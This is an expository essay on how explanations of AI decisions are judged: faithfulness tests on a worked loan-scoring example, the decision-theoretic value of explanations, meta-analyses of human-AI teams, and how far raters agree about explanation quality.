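An explanation that identifies certain inputs as important is a claim about the model that an experimenter can check. With text, one method is to erase the words the explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes. Erasing the lowest-ranked words should not change it.

Erasing an entry on a loan form doesn't always make it neutral. If the lender's program reads a blank income as zero, our applicant's score falls from 49 to 19, the score of someone with no income. A more sensible test replaces the entry with an ordinary value, such as the average. With no missed payments, she scores 64 and is approved. With the average income of €40,000, she scores 59 and misses the loan by one point. With the average five years at her address, she scores 55. Changing her time in the job leaves her score at 49, whatever value the experimenter uses.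 The test therefore shows that the sentence about her job fails, without anyone being asked how convincing it is.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe two measures that generalise this idea. Comprehensiveness is how much the output changes when we remove the inputs that the explanation ranks highest. Sufficiency is how far those inputs produce the output on their own. Removing the missed payment reverses the refusal, so an explanation that names only this payment does well on comprehensiveness. It does poorly on sufficiency, because if we keep the missed payment and set everything else to the average, the score is 65 and the lender approves. If we keep her income as well, the score is 55 and the lender refuses, so the missed payment and the income are sufficient together.

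The test's result depends on an unstated choice of which people to take the replacement values from. If the average applicant earned €42,000 instead of €40,000, replacing our applicant's income would give her 61 points, and that replacement too would reverse the refusal. The experimenter could instead take the values from people who only just passed, who on average earn €30,000 and have 0.4 missed payments and three years at their address. In that case, no single replacement would get her the loan.

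| Entry replaced | Average applicant, income €40,000 | Average applicant, income €42,000 | Applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | **64** | **64** | 58 |
| Income | 59 | **61** | 49 |
| Years at address | 55 | 55 | 51 |
| Time in job | 49 | 49 | 49 |

(Scores in bold reverse the refusal.)

Her file and the lender's formula are the same in every column. Whether her income caused the refusal depends on what income it is compared with, and the formula doesn't determine that choice. An applicant wondering whether to look for a better job may want to compare her income with a salary she could realistically get, while an auditor may want to compare it with the average for all applicants.

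The recipient's purpose still matters here, but only as part of the question. "Would she have got the loan on €42,000?" has the same true answer for the applicant, the officer and the auditor. Hempel accepted this role for purpose when he said that an inquiry determines which fact about Vesuvius needs explaining. As the bottom row of the table shows, no purpose can make time in the job matter, whatever the comparison, because the formula gives it no weight. The facts alone cannot support an unqualified ranking of reasons. In a letter, the statement "Your main reason was X" depends on a comparison, and the reader can't tell which one.

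Replacement can also produce impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old who has held the same job for 25 years. The lender's formula would still score him sensibly, but a model trained on real applicants might not, and we would then learn little from his score about how the model scores real people.

### When a language model gives its own reasons

When a large language model writes out reasons for its own answer, those reasons are further output from the same system, not a direct report of its internal workings. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss a similar case, in which a component learns from human-written explanations to produce text about a model's decisions. Such training favours text that sounds like a person's reasons and does not guarantee that the text is faithful to how the model made its decision.

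The replacement test works here too. An experimenter could give a language model our applicant's file and ask for a decision with reasons, then clear the missed payment and ask again. If the refusal becomes an approval, and the reasons for the refusal had mentioned only her income, the explanation left out something that affected the decision. The experimenter can count how often this happens across many files, including only those where the change altered the decision, since otherwise the explanation was correct to omit the payment. The experimenter should also run each version several times, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time.

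A low omission rate would not show that the explanations were faithful. A model could omit nothing by listing every entry in every file, and the applicant still wouldn't know which entry had affected the decision.

### Is every simplified explanation false?

A short explanation of a complicated model leaves things out, so for some inputs it will imply the wrong output. Jacovi and Goldberg think this makes strict faithfulness practically unattainable. They also think researchers waste effort by finding a counterexample to one method after another. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for only some inputs.

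Critics of explainable AI draw a harsher conclusion. Babic and colleagues, whom Fleisher quotes, call explanations added after the fact "fool's gold" that leaves people with "ersatz understanding". LIME produces explanations of this kind. It takes the case to be explained, such as a refused application, makes many copies with a different income or debt, and runs the original model on each one. Then it fits a simple linear model to the results, giving most weight to the copies most like the original case, and reports which features matter in the simple model. In Fleisher's version of the critics' argument, the simple model computes something different from the original model and sometimes gives different answers. An explanation with both of these problems probably doesn't provide much understanding, so the critics conclude that explanations like LIME's don't provide much either.

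Fleisher accepts the first two claims. A simple model that always matched the complicated one would make the complicated one unnecessary. He denies the third, because scientists learn a great deal from models they know are false. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its quantity and temperature as if the molecules did not interact. Molecules do interact, and a more complicated equation accounts for this, but the simple law is close enough in many conditions and shows a real regularity. A well-known model of why vampire bats share food assumes that the population is infinite and that bats reproduce asexually. These false assumptions leave out limited resources and the random mixing of genes in sexual reproduction, so that biologists can see the long-term benefit of sharing. Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealizations.

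Fleisher argues that LIME similarly leaves out most of what a model does so that the pattern people need stands out. He accepts that people's interests help select that pattern. LIME concentrates on small changes to the inputs, which is useful because an applicant is more likely to manage a small change than a huge one.

Suppose the lender revises its formula so that a missed payment takes 15 points off the score of people who earn less than €50,000 and only 5 off everyone else's. A linear model fitted around our applicant would give a penalty of 15 points. This is wrong for the formula as a whole but right for her and for anyone with a similar income, and it becomes true if we add "for incomes below €50,000". Many simplified explanations are likewise false only if they are read as covering more cases than they do.

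Woodward's account explains why the gas law counts as an idealization and the sentence about the job does not, although both can give correct forecasts. Within its range, the gas law correctly predicts what will happen if someone compresses the gas. The sentence about the job has no range in which it is right about what happens if someone changes only the applicant's time in the job. It gave the right forecast for the applicant who stayed at both her job and her address only because her years at the address went up at the same time.

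Another part of the defence is weaker. Fleisher says that an obviously false value can serve as a flag, as when a physicist reads that molecules don't interact and takes it to mean that the interactions are too small to matter. LIME also greys out the parts of an image that it treats as unimportant. This works for readers who know that the value isn't literally true. But a loan applicant can't tell from a zero bar whether the lender's formula counts a factor at all, so a false zero that is useful to an expert can mislead a customer. Fleisher also concedes that current methods may often fall short of the standards for a good scientific model. LIME and SHAP can rank different features as most important for the same decision. Both may be right if they are making different comparisons, as with the columns of the table, but if they are making the same comparison, at least one is wrong.

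Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, is willing to give up more. He thinks that explanations meant to let people assess whether a decision was justified can often do without completeness, and even without realism about how a system computes its output. People are opaque too, and we explain a light sentence by saying that the judge believed the offender was remorseful and wanted to rehabilitate him, without asking about the judge's neurons. Zerilli argues that in many cases an explanation of a machine's decision is good enough if it has roughly this form, with something like beliefs and aims, and tracks what the system does.

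Because of the second condition, much still depends on the facts. "The lender wanted reliable borrowers and took your short time in the job as a bad sign" has exactly the form he describes, but it fails because the lender would have made the same decision if she had been in the job for twenty years.

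## The view that success at the task decides

A loan officer who reads why the lender's program recommends a refusal still has to decide whether to lend. On the third view, the explanation is valid so far as it helps him decide well, because that is what he wanted it for. An explanation fails on this view if it is true and complete but he decides as he would have without it, or if he finds it perfectly clear but then makes more mistakes.

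The computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim stated an early version of this view in 2017, when they sorted tests of explanations into three levels. At the first level, real users do the real task. For example, loan officers would decide actual applications, some with explanations and some without, and the experimenter would count their mistakes. At the second level, lay people do a simplified task, such as using an explanation to predict what the lender's formula will do with an invented applicant. At the third level, no people take part, and the researcher measures a property of the explanation itself, such as how many conditions a rule contains.

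Each level costs less than the one before but is further from the loan decision. Short rules are evidence of better lending only if officers who get them make fewer mistakes, and researchers have to test that with officers. For a long time few did. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) notes that earlier experiments had mostly measured interpretability, trust and satisfaction. A person can report all three and still miss an error the AI has made.

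### What the best possible decision-maker would gain

To say that an explanation improved a decision, one needs to know how much improvement was possible. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, work this out with decision theory. They describe a task by four things:

- the states, s, which are the ways the world might be, such as "this applicant qualifies" and "this applicant doesn't"
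- the actions, a, such as approving and refusing
- the payoff, u(a, s), which scores each action in each state
- the prior, p(s), which gives the probability of each state before anyone looks at the case.

The decision-maker then sees a signal, v, which can include the applicant's file, the program's recommendation and an explanation. The best average payoff that anyone could get from signals of that kind is

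R(V) = Σᵥ p(v) · maxₐ Σₛ p(s | v) · u(a, s)

In words: for each signal, work out how probable each state now is, choose the action with the highest expected payoff, and average the results over all the signals. Someone who sees no signal has to take the same action every time, and can get at most

R(∅) = maxₐ Σₛ p(s) · u(a, s)

The value of the signal is the difference, R(V) − R(∅).

The ideal decision-maker in these formulas knows the joint distribution of signals and states, that is, how often each combination of file, recommendation and explanation goes with each true answer. He also draws the right conclusion from it every time. No loan officer knows this much or reasons this well, but the formulas set an upper limit on performance, and one can then measure how close real people come to it.

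Suppose the lender's program handles 100 applications, and half the applicants qualify. A decision is right, and earns one point, if it matches what the formula would give on a correct file. The program refuses 50 people and approves 50, with 10 mistakes in each group, so it is right in 80 cases. In each of the 10 wrong refusals, the explanation cites a missed payment that the officer knows the bank recorded by mistake. The explanation never cites such a payment when the program is right. The wrong approvals come from out-of-date incomes, which the officer cannot spot.

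| What the ideal officer sees | His best policy | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Approve everyone, or refuse everyone | 50 |
| The recommendation | Follow it | 80 |
| The recommendation and the explanation | Follow it, unless the explanation cites a payment he knows to be a mistake | 90 |

The explanation can therefore add at most 10 right decisions to the recommendation. A team of real officers that scores 83 has achieved 3 of those 10, or 30% of the possible gain.

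That is a net figure. The officers may have corrected three of the program's mistakes and accepted its other recommendations, or corrected seven and wrongly overruled it four times. The figure also doesn't measure the explanation's effect on these officers. If they score 76 with the recommendation alone, because they overrule it too often, the explanation has added 7 correct decisions, although they still fall 7 short of the ceiling. Guo and colleagues call the difference between scores with and without the explanation its behavioural value. Measuring it requires an experiment, whereas a researcher can calculate the ceiling from data on past cases.

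The gain of 10 decisions is also relative to giving the officer the recommendation alone. If the ideal officer had the whole file, the explanation would add nothing, because the program produces it from the file and the recommendation, and he could work out everything in it himself. Guo and colleagues prove this for every explanation produced this way. Anyone who gives an officer both the file and an explanation is therefore assuming that he falls short of the ideal, perhaps because he has only ten minutes to read forty entries.

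For this reason they measure the potential of a task by R(X) − R(∅), where X is the full file. This difference does not depend on the explanation. If it is small, even perfect use of the file would barely improve the decisions, and no explanation of the file is likely to help. In their medical example, a physician decides from a chest X-ray whether to order a biopsy, and perfect use of the available information would raise the payoff by about a quarter. LIME, SHAP and two kinds of worked case would each raise it far less on their own, so a physician would still have to get most of the benefit from the X-ray.

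The same explanations can be useless for another task. Suppose a colleague has to decide which of the 100 applicants to investigate for giving a false identity. Ten of them did, and they are spread evenly, with one among the 10 files with the mistaken payment, four among the other refusals and five among the approvals. Nothing else in the explanations sets them apart. Without explanations, her best policy is to investigate nobody, which is right 90 times. When an explanation cites a mistaken payment, the applicant is still honest nine times out of ten, so her best policy and her 90 correct decisions stay the same, even though the explanations are as faithful as they were for the loan officer.

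### Two experiments, measured against the ceiling

Guo and colleagues applied the method to two published experiments. In the first, by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Without explanations, their decisions achieved only about a fifth of the gain that the reviews made possible, which left plenty of room for improvement. Explaining with LIME heatmaps raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and explaining with similar reviews raised it by 8.

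But heatmaps that highlighted words at random also raised it by 7 points.

Random highlighting carries no information about whether a review is genuine. It may have made people read more carefully or take the program more seriously, but the figures don't show which. On a strict reading of the third view, the random heatmap was a fairly good explanation whatever the reason. It is more sensible to conclude that experimenters who want to attribute a gain to an explanation's content should compare it with an uninformative explanation as well as with no explanation. The LIME heatmaps gained about 3 points over the random ones, and the margins of error of the two results overlap.

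The second experiment is in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), by Bansal, Wu and colleagues. They had noticed that in earlier studies explanations improved results only where the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the team, so people could have done better still by letting the AI decide. They therefore looked for complementary performance, where the team does better than both the person alone and the AI alone, and used an AI about as accurate as the participants.

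In the part that Guo and colleagues re-analysed, participants judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. The effects of the explanations ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. Guo and colleagues found that the explanations contained little information that the participants' decisions didn't already reflect, and say that their method would have predicted the result. Applying it would have required only a pilot with a few participants and no explanations.

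### Must people be able to check the answer?

The loan officer in the example benefits because he can check the explanation against something he knows. In 2024, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who had both worked on the study with Bansal, argued more generally that an explanation helps someone decide only if it lets them verify the AI's answer.

Suppose a program reports that 8,051 is not a prime number. If it explains that 83 × 97 = 8,051, anyone who can multiply can confirm the answer, even though finding those factors is much harder than checking them. A heatmap of the digits that most influenced the program would not help anyone confirm it. If Fok and Weld are right, it is no surprise that explanations of loan decisions and diagnoses often disappoint, since those answers seldom come with anything as easy to check as a pair of factors.

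Guo and colleagues reject the requirement that an explanation help the user verify the answer. They argue that verifiability and usefulness coincide only where the explanation directly reveals the true state, and that Fok and Weld ignore the other ways in which explanations, recommendations and files can be related. Suppose another program is right in 80 of 100 cases. Its explanation gives years at address as the main reason in 20 cases, and it is wrong in 12 of them. It is wrong in 8 of the other 80. An officer who overrules the program whenever the main reason is years at address will be right in 12 + 72 = 84 cases. He does this without verifying any answers, although 8 of the 20 decisions he overrules were right.

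Even the officer who knows about the mistaken payment knows only that the program's reason is false, and its answer may still be right. An applicant on €20,000 with two years at her address and one wrongly recorded missed payment scores 39. Correcting the record raises her score to 54, but the lender still refuses her. In the example, I stipulated that the program was wrong every time it cited a mistaken payment. If it were wrong only most of those times, the officer would be relying on a correlation too.

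So explanations can help without verification, but the officer in the second case has to know that the program is wrong in 12 of those 20 cases. The ideal decision-maker knows this by definition. A real officer has to learn it from how past decisions turned out, and many never do. Guo and colleagues accept that someone who knows nothing about how files or recommendations relate to the truth can benefit only if the explanation states that information directly, for instance by giving the probability that the recommendation is right. Fok and Weld's requirement is probably a good guide for someone new to a system, but it is too strict for someone with a record of the system's past successes and failures.

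### Do most explanations fail?

One objection to the third view is that very few explanations would pass its test. In hundreds of experiments on decisions made with AI, explanations have made little difference on average.

Someone who gets a recommendation with an explanation often does better than someone who gets no help, but the recommendation alone may account for all of the improvement. *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes an early meta-analysis that pooled the results of 44 experiments from nine papers. Performance improved when people had an AI's output with an explanation, but not significantly more than when they had the output alone.

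The best-known later analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to give explanations less attention.

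Vaccaro and colleagues found that it mattered more whether the person or the AI was better at the task to begin with. In one set of experiments they discuss, an AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. With photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. They suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

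A result of "no significant difference" does not rule out that explanations have an effect. The experiments with explanations differed from those without in many other ways, and effects varied greatly between experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that explanations work differently with different types of AI, but they had too few studies to test this.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, made the more direct comparison, between people who had an AI's output with an explanation and people who had only the output. The review covered 27 articles, with 7,706 participants in all, on tasks in which people choose among fixed options. People who had explanations performed slightly better. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true gain may be even smaller. The type of explanation (feature attribution,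 counterfactual or example) made no significant difference.

The most recent analysis, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, is more favourable to explanations. It pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI and found that people gained more from AI, compared with working alone, when it provided an explanation (p = 0.002). This gives reason to doubt that the older finding holds for every kind of system, but it is weak evidence that the explanations caused the larger gain. The analysis compares different studies, which may have differed in other ways, and the baseline is people working without AI. The team also tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and calls the results exploratory. AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers made only small checks.

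Explanations can also make people do worse at a task. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 participants who saw only an AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was about the same with neutral explanations, but lower in the two conditions where the researchers adjusted how persuasive the explanations were.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, offer a reason for the poor average. They went back to the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer as they went along. The typical participant worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback. Berger and colleagues then compared how far the human-AI team beat the better of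 the two alone:

| Results with explanations | Number of results | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Where there were no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This pattern fits Guo and colleagues' claim that an explanation can help through its track record, provided people need feedback to learn that record. But the evidence is weak. The first row rests on few results, and its interval includes zero. None of the experiments randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so the better results in the studies with feedback may have another cause.

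A defender of the third view can accept all these findings. If most explanations don't improve decisions, that counts against the explanations. A standard that they all passed would do little to help us choose between them. The findings are more of a problem for anyone who recommends explanations *because* they improve decisions.

### Widening the range of tasks

Most of these experiments gave an explanation to someone who was deciding one case at a time. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, accept that explanations do not reliably help such people, but they look at a much wider range of tasks. Their subject is interpretability research, which investigates how AI models work, often by examining their internal parts. They call such research actionable if it leads someone to do something outside the research that they would not otherwise have done. For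 example, developers may correct their training data, engineers may find out where a system is likely to fail, and regulators may be able to audit it.

In the loan example, the officer can save 10 applicants from a wrong decision by reading explanations one at a time. A developer who reads the same 10 explanations might notice that the mistaken payments all come from one faulty data feed, and repair it. The program would then be right in 90 cases, and the explanations would no longer help the officer. An experiment that tested only officers would miss this repair, which was the most valuable use of the explanations. Orgad and colleagues give a real case, in which Koh and Liang (2017) traced a model's behaviour to individual training examples, found some with the wrong labels and improved its accuracy.

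This reply could make the third view too easy to satisfy, because one can nearly always imagine somebody who might use an explanation. Orgad and colleagues guard against this by asking how concrete the proposed action is and whether anyone has shown that it works. "Could inform safety research" scores low on both counts. Their more detailed criteria depend on the kind of action:

- If developers use an explanation to change a model, the result should beat simpler methods, such as rewording the instructions or training the model further. The change should also carry over to other settings and leave unrelated abilities intact.
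- If people use explanations while working with a model, their performance on the task should improve. They should be able to understand the explanations, and should get similar ones when they repeat a case or alter it slightly.
- If regulators use them, the explanations should make oversight more practicable or cheaper than blunt measures such as halting a system's use, and non-experts should be able to follow them.

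Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark on which rewording a language model's instructions or training it further often controlled its behaviour better than methods based on its internal workings. They concede that many lines of research still lack decisive evidence of an advantage over such simpler methods.

They also require faithfulness for the first kind of action. If an explanation names the part of a model that does a certain job, changing that part should change how the model does the job in the way the explanation predicts. On this point the third view agrees with the second. A random heatmap can improve somebody's guesses about hotel reviews, but a developer who repairs whatever it highlights will repair the wrong thing. The more a task involves changing the system, the less likely a false explanation is to help with it.

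### What a payoff leaves out

The calculation needs a payoff, and someone has to choose it. Sometimes the only difficulty is that nobody knows the exact figures. A doctor may not be able to say how much worse it is to miss a disease than to order a needless biopsy, and the answer may differ between young and old patients. Guo and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation for a range of payoffs and report the worst result.

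Success at the task can't decide which explanation is better when people disagree about whose success counts. Suppose the lender refuses applicants over a missed payment but wants fewer complaints, and those who read "You have been in your job too briefly" complain less often than those who read the real reason. The false letter is then the better explanation for the lender but the worse one for applicants, because someone whose record contains a mistake has no reason to ask for a correction. We can use the theory to calculate the letter's value to either of them, but not to decide which of them the letter should serve.

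Sometimes the recipient has nothing to decide. If the refused applicant is about to emigrate and will never deal with this lender again, no reason could change anything she does, so every letter, true or false, has zero value to her. Many people would still say that the lender owes her the true reason, out of respect for someone whose plans it has upset. Adding a value for receiving an honest answer wouldn't settle the matter, because the size of that value would depend on how much one thinks the lender owes her, which is the question at issue.

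Curiosity raises a similar problem. Hempel's question about how long the eruption of Vesuvius lasted has better and worse answers, although nobody plans to act on them. Orgad and colleagues discuss the computer scientist David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven research because nobody can yet tell which methods will prove useful. They agree that such work has value and ask only that the field keep track of what its findings make possible. But Bau still justifies the research by its eventual practical use, whereas someone who wants to know about Vesuvius may not care whether the answer has any.

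Learning fits the theory better because it does improve decisions, though only later ones. An officer who studies explanations for six months might learn to recognise recording errors without them. He might also start to rely on the program and stop checking. Few of the experiments could have detected either effect. About nine in ten of the results that Berger and colleagues re-examined came from a single session, and Vaccaro and colleagues say that the estimates in *AutoAnalysis* don't establish what happens to learning or skills over time. Suppose the explanations distract the officer, so that he makes two extra mistakes in his first hundred files, but he then makes five fewer in every hundred after that. After two hundred files he has made three fewer mistakes overall, but an experiment that stopped after the first hundred would have recorded only the two extra ones.

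## How far people agree about the same explanation

Two loan officers can read the same explanation of a loan refusal and disagree about whether it is good. They may have different needs, because one has to check the file and the other has to answer the applicant's complaint. They may only have different tastes, as when one prefers charts but works just as well from a sentence. Or the disagreement may be noise, and each might have answered differently on another day.

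If people judge the same explanation differently because they need different things from it, that supports the view that the recipient's understanding decides whether an explanation is good. Differences due to taste or noise don't support that view. Someone who thinks the facts decide whether an explanation is good can accept all three kinds of variation, but still has to choose what to put in the letter, so it helps to know whether different applicants need different letters.

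### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of cases in which two raters agree, but it misleads when nearly all ratings are the same. Two people who call almost everything "good" will usually agree even if neither of them reads the explanations. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same ratings were assigned at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and an alpha of 0 means no more agreement than chance.

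Suppose the two officers each label 10 explanations "good" or "poor" and agree on 8, so Dₒ = 0.2. Dₑ is the chance that two labels drawn at random from all 20, without replacement, differ. If 10 labels are "good" and 10 are "poor", then whichever kind is drawn first, 10 of the remaining 19 are of the other kind. So Dₑ = 10/19 = 0.53, and α = 0.62.

Now suppose the officers still agree on 8 of the 10 explanations, but 18 of the 20 labels are "good". Two labels drawn at random would differ with a probability of only 2 × 18/20 × 2/19 = 0.19. The officers differ on 2 of the 10 explanations, or 0.2, so they agree slightly less than chance would predict, and α = −0.06. Each time one officer calls an explanation poor, the other calls it good.

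On a five-point scale, researchers usually count a large gap between ratings as worse than a small one, often by squaring it. Alpha then falls when one rater is harsher than another, even if they prefer the same things. Say one officer gives three explanations 1, 2 and 3 points, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5. The squared gap is 4 for each explanation, which is also the average for two ratings drawn at random from the six, so alpha is 0. But both officers rank the explanations the same way, so Kendall's tau, which measures only order, would be 1. A low alpha therefore doesn't prove that people want different explanations.

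### Film viewers who hardly agree

Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, studied explanations of film recommendations. Their recommender looks for a path through a database from a film someone has watched to one they haven't. For example, it might suggest *Dark Water* to someone who has watched *Interstellar*, because the database lists both as dramas. A language model then wrote explanations for the viewer. The researchers varied what they told this model, so that only some explanations could draw on the true path.

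In the part of the study with human raters, 216 people each rated eight explanations from 1 to 5 on six scales: satisfaction, persuasiveness, the transparency of the system, how well the person understood why the film had appeared, whether the explanation would help them notice a wrong recommendation, and how good the recommendation was. Each person saw only one of the five sets of explanations, and about 17 people rated each explanation.

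They hardly agreed. Alpha ranged from 0.04 to 0.11 across the five sets, whereas researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. The average ratings nevertheless differed clearly between the sets:

| What the writing model received | Average rating from people | Average rating from 14 language models |
|---|---|---|
| Description of a lay viewer, aim of transparency | 3.63 | 3.55 |
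| Description of a lay viewer, viewing history, aim of transparency | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| Description of a lay viewer, viewing history | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Viewing history | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| The recommender's true path | 3.12 | 2.61 |

People gave the highest ratings to explanations from a model that knew neither what the viewer had watched nor how the recommender had chosen the film. When the instructions left out the viewer's preferences, the model made up a viewing history or a favorite genre. People gave the lowest ratings to the only explanations that could be faithful to the recommender.

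This doesn't show that people prefer false explanations as such. The faithful explanations were about 28 words long, usually in a single sentence, and people tended to rate longer explanations higher (a rank correlation of 0.46). The raters were also judging recommendations made for somebody else, so they had little chance of noticing that a viewing history was false. Someone who reads "because you love horror films" about herself may well notice if it is false.

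The alphas may also be low because there were few differences in quality for people to agree about, much as with the officers who labelled almost everything "good". Wardatzky and colleagues calculated the alphas within each set, and all 20 explanations in a set came from the same recipe. Since nobody saw two sets, the alphas don't show whether individuals agree about which recipe is best.

Differences in how harshly people rated can't explain all the disagreement, because people also ranked the explanations differently. The average tau between two people in the same group was between 0.08 and 0.24. This figure is rough because each person saw only 8 of the 20 explanations in their set and, given how the researchers drew them, two people had only about three in common on average.

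We also learn little from the study about how people's needs affect their judgments. Everyone had the same task and was judging on behalf of a stranger, so differences in what they themselves needed to know had little effect.

Their disagreement probably didn't come from reading the texts differently. Two of the researchers independently checked 180 explanations for the kinds of information they contained, such as the viewer's history or the workings of the recommender, and agreed every time. People can apparently agree completely about what an explanation contains and still disagree about how good it is.

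The language models that rated the explanations disagreed more about the scores than about the order. Their alphas were low too, averaging 0.21 for the large open models and 0.03 for the small ones. But pairs of models ranked the explanations fairly similarly on average (a tau of 0.66), like the officers who gave 1, 2, 3 and 3, 4, 5. People's ratings of the same explanation were more spread out than the models' ratings.

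Grok, the model closest to the human ratings, agreed with them at an alpha of 0.45. At first sight this is odd, because it means that Grok agreed with people much better than people agreed with each other. Wardatzky and colleagues don't state how they combined the human ratings for this comparison, but averaging them would produce such a result, because individual quirks partly cancel out in an average. If we treat alpha as roughly the correlation between two individual raters, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the expected correlation between the averages of two separate groups of k raters:

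r = kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

With α = 0.08 and 17 raters in each group, the correlation between two groups' average ratings (r) is about 0.60. One person's rating of a film explanation is almost useless for predicting another person's, but the average of 17 ratings is somewhat informative.

### Which words justify a decision

People agree better when they answer a narrower question. Researchers who build systems to detect hate speech often ask annotators to label a post and to mark the words that justify the label. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, worked with two such collections:

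| Collection | Annotators per post | Alpha for labels | Alpha for marked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 English posts (normal, offensive or hate speech) | 3 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| 7,000 Brazilian comments about politicians (offensive or not) | 2 experts | 0.75 | 0.62 |

These figures are much higher than those for the film explanations, but they measure how far annotators agreed when giving their own reasons, whereas the film viewers judged the quality of reasons that someone else had written. Two annotators can mark the same insult and still disagree about whether marking it is a helpful way to explain the decision.

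The usual practice is to keep only the words that most annotators marked, so a word marked by one of three annotators is dropped. Muscato and colleagues argue for keeping such words at a lower weight, because the minority may have a reasonable reading of the post. They trained models both ways and tested how well each ranked the words annotators had marked above the others. On the English posts, the best model trained on weighted words scored 0.80, against 0.75 for a similar model trained on the majority's words. On the Brazilian comments, where the experts agreed more about the words, the majority version did slightly better (0.83 against 0.81).

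If minority choices were only slips, keeping them probably wouldn't help much, so the English result is evidence that some of the disagreement is real. The evidence is weak because the gain was small, the models all used the same fixed random seed, and weighted training can help a model for other reasons.

### Why mathematicians agree

Mathematicians seem to agree far more about explanations. Mejía-Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematicians' Assessments of the Explanatory Value of Proofs*, showed 38 mathematicians several proofs of one proposition, two at a time, and asked which of each pair explained better. Researchers can calculate a score for each proof from such choices, much as one can rank football teams from their match results. The study found extremely high agreement among the mathematicians.

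Part of the contrast may come from how agreement is measured. Studies of this kind usually split the judges into two halves and compare their rankings, which shows how stable the group's ranking is. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if individual judgments correlate at only 0.3, the averages of two groups of 19 people would correlate at 0.89. A group's ranking can therefore be very stable although individuals disagree a fair amount. Even the film viewers' correlation of 0.08 would rise to 0.62, though that would hardly count as extremely high.

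Three obvious factors could explain the rest of the difference: the mathematicians were experts, they compared proofs in pairs instead of giving marks, and all the proofs were of the same proposition.

Expertise probably helps people agree. Mathematicians, for example, learn from similar textbooks and spend years reading each other's proofs. The two experts on Brazilian comments also agreed better than the annotators of English posts, though they had fewer categories to choose from and the posts were different. But people with the same profession often disagree. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025), 32 clinicians ranked four methods of explaining predictions about patients. For ease of understanding, they ranked the method that shows records of similar patients first, second, third and last about equally often. Yet they largely agreed about using it in real clinical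 work, where it was their least preferred method.

Comparing pairs removes the difference between harsh and lenient raters, and people don't have to decide what "4 out of 5" means, but they can still disagree. In *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), 14 health professionals in Bangladesh chose between explanations of the same assessment of a mother's health risk. For the low-risk and medium-risk cases, 11 of the 14 preferred a combination of rules and feature attributions to either method alone. For the more complex high-risk case, only 8 did. All 14 had less than five years of clinical experience, so a gap between beginners and veterans can't explain the split. The drop from 11 to 8 is only three people and may be chance.

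I think it matters at least as much that the proofs all establish the same proposition. A mathematician's interest in the result can't lead them to prefer one proof over another, whereas a film viewer who rates two explanations is also reacting to two different films. Proofs of one proposition can also differ greatly in how they work, which gives the judges something to agree about, while the film explanations in each set all followed one recipe.

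A fairly cheap experiment could distinguish between these possible causes. Mathematicians and students would judge the same proofs, with half of each group comparing pairs and the other half giving marks out of 5. If, when comparing pairs, the students agreed with each other as much as the mathematicians did, expertise would matter less than it appears to. The experimenter could then repeat the study with proofs of different propositions.

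Even very high agreement would not show that the judges are right. Mejía-Ramos and colleagues found that the mathematicians' assessments conflicted with some claims in the philosophical literature about which types of proof are explanatory. The philosophers may be wrong, but the mathematicians could also agree because the same training gave them the same taste.

### Doctors, patients and AI specialists

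We can often say in advance why different groups should need different explanations. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026) argue in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* that a physician needs causal detail that can justify a treatment, while a patient needs an everyday-language account that connects symptoms with their causes. Physicians also differ among themselves. An emergency doctor looks for a nearby cause that she can change at once, such as a blocked airway, while a specialist in prevention looks for distant causes, such as diet or inherited risk.

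*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use a system's output and what to do about it, while the AI experts were more concerned with technical characteristics and performance measures. A study of 16 people can show that these differences exist, but not how common they are. The interviews also record what people say they want, which may not be what would help them.

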